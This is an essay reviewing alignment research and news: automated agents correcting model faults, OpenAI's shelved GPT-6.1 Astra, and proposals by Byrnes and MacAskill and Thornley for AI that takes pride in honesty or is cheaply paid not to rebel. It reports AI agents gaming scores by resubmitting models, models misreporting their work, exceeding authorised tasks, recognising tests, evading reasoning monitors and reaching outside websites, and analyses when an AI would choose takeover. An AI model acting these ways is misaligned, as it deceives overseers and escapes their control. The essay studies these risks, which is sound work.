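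But a planted fault could also be harder to remove, because training a model on thousands of examples of a single fault may establish it more firmly than a slight bias in raters' preferences would. On the other hand, ordinary reinforcement learning can reward a trait over a huge number of attempts, and together with useful skills. The experiments by He and colleagues can't show which effect is larger. Their best evidence about an unplanted fault is that, after fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B followed cues far less often than it had before they planted anything.

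*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, covers only faults that had not been deliberately planted. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, one at a time, in released open models. The faults included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and power seeking. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, had about half an hour on one processor to try it, and saw the scores before trying again.

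For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five tests, and the score for a fault was the geometric mean of the shares closed on its tests, so a method that failed to improve one test scored zero overall. This makes it hard for an agent to succeed by fixing only one sign of a fault.

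The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults but did not eliminate them. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In experiments on sycophancy that tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

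Nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on those of its own answers in which it hadn't given in to the user. So the model could already behave well, and training made it do so more often. This fits the idea that a language model has a repertoire of characters, but it also suggests that the flatterer may still be among them after training.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so their study provides little evidence about how durable the improvements are. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

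Their approach needs a test for each fault, and pride has no agreed test even in people. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that where people have to judge the research themselves, automated work could contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Developers would then believe they had corrected a model when they hadn't.

### The model that OpenAI held back

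In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than the previous one in the company's own tests. GPT-6.1 sometimes misreported what it had done and, without checking with users, tended to go beyond the tasks they had authorised. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI planted these faults.

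Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, found it difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. This resembles the worry that preventing pride would weaken effort. If training rewards an agent for persisting, it may learn to keep going when it should ask permission, and a correction that makes it ask more often could also make it give up sooner.

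OpenAI said it would look for the cause, and it planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The decision to shelve the model shows that tests can catch a fault before release, but not that OpenAI could remove it.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in his review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the report, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. The comparison is with GPT-6, not the shelved GPT-6.1, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-6.1's misreporting OpenAI managed to remove.

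GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both make it harder to tell whether a correction has worked, since a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in actual use. OpenAI has also restricted its models' access as well as retraining them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems after some of them reached outside websites, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

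## Designing AI systems whose wants are safe to keep

Cutting off a model's internet access limits what it can do but does not change what it is trying to get. A designer could instead use channelling, which means accepting that a system will want something and choosing a want that does little harm when the system satisfies it. Byrnes has proposed a way to channel pride, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed a way to channel greed.

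### An AI that takes pride in honesty

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that a company has built a powerful brain-like AI that pursues reward and doesn't care whom it hurts. Other groups will soon be able to build one too, and the programmers ask him what reward function to write.

Byrnes would like an AI to work out how people could protect themselves from dangerous AI systems, and then tell them. If it only wants people to like its plan, it will write one that sounds good. If it wants them to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take control of them to ensure it. So it has to care about being honest, and nobody knows how to write that directly as a reward function. But some people become honest, and Byrnes thinks this is largely because they take pride in it. He would therefore start from the innate rewards that he believes produce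 this pride.

Sympathy Reward makes other people's happiness pleasant. An AI with only this reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is meant to prevent that by making the AI care what people would think of it. The same concern stops us from slipping an antidepressant into a friend's drink.

Byrnes would leave out the rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for picking fights with them, and he sees no use for the drive to feel feared. So he would try to prevent one kind of pride, the enjoyment of making others submit. He would keep the desire to be well thought of and try to attach it to honesty. He isn't sure that leaving out spite would have no side effects, because he thinks people understand one another's feelings partly by briefly feeling them, so an AI without spite might fail to recognise it in others.

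### Two routes to pride

Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. In the person-first route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and feels proud. In the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving wine. He is excited when someone else knows a lot about it, and this excitement turns into admiration. Approval Reward then makes him want the admiration of the people he now admires, and he becomes proud of his knowledge.

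Programmers taking the desire-first route would make confusion unpleasant for an AI and understanding delightful. Byrnes hopes the AI would then come to admire people who think clearly and say what they have found, and take pride in doing the same. He believes his own scruples about honesty developed this way. He also suspects there is a more direct mechanism, in which thinking about what you enjoy affects how you imagine other people's reactions, but he is still unsure how it works.

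The person-first route looks simpler, but programmers couldn't easily control how the AI earned approval. They could pick an honest man called Hugh and arrange for the AI to want his approval, which is more control than parents have over whom their teenagers admire. But Hugh might approve of flattering answers as well as honest ones. Since both would please him, the AI would probably learn to please him and, in Adam Smith's terms, want praise more than it wanted to deserve it.

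Byrnes also thinks that seeming honest is easier for an AI to learn than being honest, because it has to learn how it comes across anyway to predict people's reactions. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that an AI would learn to avoid getting caught misleading people before it learned not to mislead them, because people who catch it get annoyed straight away. If so, programmers couldn't solve the problem by stopping training before the bad motive appeared.

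This is a good reason to distrust the person-first route, but the desire-first route doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Byrnes would still have the AI talk to real people and enjoy their approval, so it could learn to please them while also learning to love clarity. He accepts that the two motives would need balancing. People who enjoy something can also want to be the best at it. Bob may love wine and still want to know more about it than his brother-in-law, and an AI that loved understanding might hide a mistake to look clever. Byrnes's main example of the desire-first route is himself, although he thinks many people doing good work on AI safety have a similar temperament.

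### Who counts, and what happens without a rival

An AI that became proud of the right things would also have to care about the right beings. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for faces and voices, which reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria. An AI's detectors might miss some people, or might respond to teddy bears and lead it to spend resources on their welfare. The AI might also learn to stop seeing a suffering person as a person, because doing so feels better. One commenter on the post adds that an AI could care about everyone, but much less about those who are far away or think differently, and might end up serving a single nation's security.

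The AI might not stay honest once nobody could punish or even catch it. A powerful AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes says that he fears getting caught in a lie only because it could conceivably happen, but that a clever enough AI could make plans that nobody would ever discover.

On the other hand, Byrnes notices that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he happily annoys people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. This suggests that he cares more about being honest and correct than about keeping people's good opinion. A commenter replies that someone who is sure he is right may also expect others to agree eventually, so Byrnes may still be counting on their approval. Byrnes also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore.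 As Byrnes acknowledges, though, some people could still oppose Lee, so the example is weak evidence about an AI that nobody could resist. Byrnes concludes that pride in being good can survive extreme differences in power, but only if designers set it up in the right way.

An honest AI could also do harm gradually. Suppose it wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and wants to follow society's norms. It wouldn't drug anyone against the norms, but it might keep nudging the norms until people thought a life on drugs was normal. Byrnes is hopeful that an intelligent AI would notice the cumulative effect of its nudges, and that its pride in respecting people would make it stop.

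He also argues that the strength of Sympathy Reward can be adjusted. If it is strong enough, the AI cares only about pleasure, and if it is weak enough, it has no effect, so some setting in between should make the AI care about people's happiness without overriding everything else. Byrnes admits this argument isn't conclusive. Sympathy might, for example, start to shift norms while it is still too weak to do enough good.

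### How long reward should shape desires

Suppose the AI's desires are good after a year of training. Should its programmers let reward go on changing them?

If they do, its desires will fit the reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and it leads to reward hacking. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of an AI whose reward depends partly on people's feedback and that learns to get good feedback by kidnapping their families.

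Under-sculpting happens when programmers stop reward from changing an AI's desires too soon. The AI keeps whatever desires it had at that moment, which may depend on accidents of its training. More seriously, those desires rest on rough concepts such as "helpfulness", and the AI will go on learning about the world. Byrnes asks whether it would be helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Our idea of helpfulness partly supports both answers. A person can think about the case, notice how he feels about it and adjust, but an AI whose desires no longer respond to reward has no similar feedback, so it might decide almost at random. Byrnes expects new technology to produce many stranger cases.

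Human compassion seems to avoid both problems to some extent, and Byrnes thinks this is because the brain stops only some of the changes. In his account, people learn from encounters with actual people to recognise when they are thinking about a person, and the brain doesn't revise that lesson when nobody is present. Someone can therefore keep feeling bad about harming people he will never meet. By contrast, an AI that is punished only when somebody sees it break a rule keeps learning that it benefits from breaking rules in secret.

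Byrnes has since qualified this explanation. He now thinks that stopping the changes doesn't make anyone kind, and by itself produces things like phobias. The reward has to respond to the right thing, such as the belief that someone is happy. He tentatively prefers to let reward keep shaping the AI's desires, as it does in people, and to rely on the AI's foresight to protect the values it already has. Protecting those values only helps if they are good to begin with.

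Byrnes calls the plan his favourite, but says "I hate it and expect it to fail", and that the alternatives look worse. He worries that people might ignore an honest AI's warnings, especially if the remedy were unpleasant. He also worries that pride built from several interacting rewards is too convoluted to stay stable when an AI becomes very powerful, though he is encouraged that studying people suggested an idea nobody would otherwise have had. A commenter doubts another part of the design, and expects friendly and hostile motives to develop together, so that a capable AI would resist attempts to keep only the friendly ones.

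### An AI that is easily satisfied

MacAskill and Thornley want to make misaligned AI systems, meaning ones with goals their developers didn't intend, cheap to satisfy. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by a research organisation, they recommend training systems to value each extra amount of money or computing power less than the last. The simplest version of their formula for the value, or utility, of having x units of resources is

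u(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

The first unit is worth 0.63 and the second adds 0.23. All the units after the fifth, up to the whole universe, together add less than 0.01.

Given a choice between one unit for certain and an even chance of 1,000 units or nothing, this system takes the certain unit, which it values at 0.63. It values 1,000 units at almost 1, so a half chance of getting them is worth about 0.50. A system that valued every unit equally would take the gamble, which yields 500 units on average.

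The same reasoning applies to a system that could try to take over the world. Suppose it thinks that it would succeed half the time and end up with nothing otherwise, and that people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating with probability 51%. Cooperation is better if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−x)) > 0.50

which is true once x is above 3.93. If a unit is $100, a promise of about $394 is enough. Spread over time, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day. A system that valued every dollar equally would want more than 98% of what it could win by taking over, because the payment is barely more likely than victory.

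The system is still greedy in the sense that it always prefers more to less. But a small, reliable income nearly satisfies it, and it doesn't take more risks as it gets richer. If it already has w units, its utility after gaining x more is 1 − e^(−w) × e^(−x). The factor e^(−w) is the same for every option, so existing wealth never changes which option is best. MacAskill and Thornley chose the formula partly for this reason.

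Making the AI too risk-averse would cause a different problem, because it could then prefer a small, likely gain from theft to a larger, less certain gain from work. Suppose it can either work for a 51% chance of the $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a unit of $100, work is worth 0.50 and theft 0.09, so the AI works. With a unit of $10, which makes it ten times as risk-averse, work is worth 0.51 and theft 0.63, so it steals.

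Paying an AI not to rebel works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to get paid than to win a rebellion. If it is 99% sure of winning and only 98% sure of getting paid, no payment will be enough. Hume's argument that greed can restrain itself has the same limit. MacAskill and Thornley therefore intend their method mainly for systems whose rebellion could still fail. People could pay these systems to reveal their real goals or to help make later systems safe. MacAskill and Thornley recommend paying with real money and building a record of kept promises.

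A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that buying off weaker systems would remove the warning a failed rebellion might give us, and the first rebellion would then come from a system nobody could stop. The reply was that a system also gives a warning when it accepts payment to reveal its bad goals, and does no damage. This is a good answer if systems take the offer and people believe what the systems reveal.

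Risk aversion can be dangerous when combined with some goals. An AI that cared only about human welfare, and was very averse to bad outcomes, might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance that people would one day suffer terribly. MacAskill and Thornley therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unlimited goal of maximising welfare. They think it is better suited to an AI that follows instructions within rules.

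### Advice that nobody can check

In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader recommended risk-averse AI over his plan. Byrnes replied that risk aversion doesn't help when people need advice they can't check. Suppose a company asks its risk-averse AI how to stop a rival's AI from destroying everyone. The company can't tell whether a plan will work until it is too late to pay or punish anyone, so it pays for one that sounds good.

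Byrnes considers three things the AI might do. It could rebel, with a 50% chance of getting everything it wants. It could offer a pleasing plan that won't work, collect its $500, and perish later with everybody else. Or it could offer an honest plan, but if people rejected it, the AI would get no money and would still perish. If people would accept the honest plan 30% of the time, honesty leads to disaster more often than rebellion does, and its best outcome is also less attractive to the AI. Making the AI more cautious therefore can't make it prefer honesty to rebellion.

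Even if something else ruled out rebellion, the AI might prefer the pleasing plan. The proposal relies on the AI preferring a sure wage now to a chance of much more later, and that same preference gives it a reason to take the $500 for bad advice and accept the disaster.

MacAskill and Thornley had already suggested that when work is hard to judge, people could promise to pay once they can tell whether it was good, examine parts of it closely, or have another AI argue against it. Paying later raises the $394 to about $633 if the AI expects to wait five years and values future money 10% less for each year of delay. These remedies work only if the AI thinks good work is more likely to get paid than bad work or rebellion is to succeed. Some safety research could meet this condition, because its faults would show up in time. Paying later seems unlikely to help in Byrnes's example, where bad advice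 would kill everyone before anyone could tell it was bad.

The commenter, who didn't write the proposal, agreed that Byrnes had found a flaw. He suggested letting the AI carry out its plans without asking for approval. It would then not need to persuade anyone, so honest work would almost certainly succeed, and it could give itself its reward. Byrnes answered that people would then have released a misaligned AI that could take whatever it wanted without risk. The commenter countered that an AI that controlled its own reward could be at least as sure of getting it as of winning a rebellion.

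I think Byrnes is right about systems this powerful. An AI that can pay itself is certain of its wage, but if taking more is equally safe, it has no reason to stop there, since its utility keeps rising slightly with every dollar. His objection applies less to MacAskill and Thornley's more limited plan, which is to pay weaker systems to help with work that people can eventually check. The remaining disagreement is whether such work would be enough to protect people from the stronger systems that follow.

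### Why not leave the wants out?

Both proposals keep a want that their designers would rather leave out. MacAskill and Thornley accept that an AI that didn't care about acquiring resources at all might be better. But they doubt that developers could build one, because resources help with almost any goal and many training tasks reward AIs for acquiring them. They would therefore rather shape this want than rely on it being absent.

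Greed is harder to leave out than pride, at least in a system that plans ahead. Programmers could keep Approval Reward out of a brain-like AI by not adding it, but Byrnes thinks the AI would then lack the only source of honesty and respect for others that he knows how to build.

An AI could instead want only to be a helpful assistant. Byrnes rejects this because most people's idea of helpfulness includes dropping a disagreement. He wants an AI that keeps arguing when someone is making an important mistake, even if the person finds it irritating. That is reasonable for an AI that advises on catastrophes, but one that reviews short stories may not need so much pride in being right.

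The proposals also differ in how easily trainers could tell whether they were rewarding the right thing. To train caution, they could offer an AI a choice between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10, then calculate the right choice from the formula. With a unit of $100, it should take the gamble, because each dollar is worth nearly as much as the last when the sums are this small. Trainers can reward honesty only if they can tell whether an answer is honest, which is hardest when honesty matters most. But an honest AI would help people notice its faults, whereas a cautious one might keep harmful goals and hold back only because acting on them wouldn't benefit it.

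### What existing models suggest

Byrnes's design is for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet and would learn differently from today's language models, so those models provide only indirect evidence about it. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, fits his distrust of the person-first route.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that Claude models can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from human writing and later training. He thinks people also learn much of their morality from culture, and points out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it. If he is right, an AI might become decent without a copy of our innate rewards. Byrnes anticipates part of this objection in his article. He says strange moral cases from science fiction aren't new to a model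 that has read huge amounts of it, and that the real test will be situations nobody has written about.

The evidence about risk aversion is more direct. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four leading models preferred safer options, and more strongly as the stakes rose. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty when little was at stake, and about 15% at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral. The researchers don't know why the models differed. The leading models may be imitating cautious people, or their post-training may have made them careful about serious decisions.

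A model that gives up 15% for certainty is far less cautious than MacAskill and Thornley want. An even chance of $10 million or nothing is worth $5 million on average, and this model would accept a guaranteed payment of about $4.25 million in its place. Of the two systems that MacAskill and Thornley describe, the much bolder one, with a unit of $1 million, would accept about $693,000, and the one with a unit of $100 would accept $69.

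Developers may be able to train models to be more cautious. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training fairly small Qwen and Gemma models (9 to 31 billion weights) on a description of their intended character made them risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. The amount of training text mattered most. The researchers leave open whether the resulting preferences are consistent enough for anyone to buy the models' cooperation. Forethought also describes early experiments by Thornley and others in which caution learned with small sums carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones.

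Those enormous sums were presumably hypothetical, since nobody could have paid them. A model can learn to answer such questions like a cautious investor without being cautious when it has a real opportunity to take what it wants. MacAskill and Thornley suggest training with real prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes of up to $100,000. That would be a better test, but the largest prize would still be far smaller than control of the world, and no one can safely give a model a real chance at that to test whether it would choose $394 instead.
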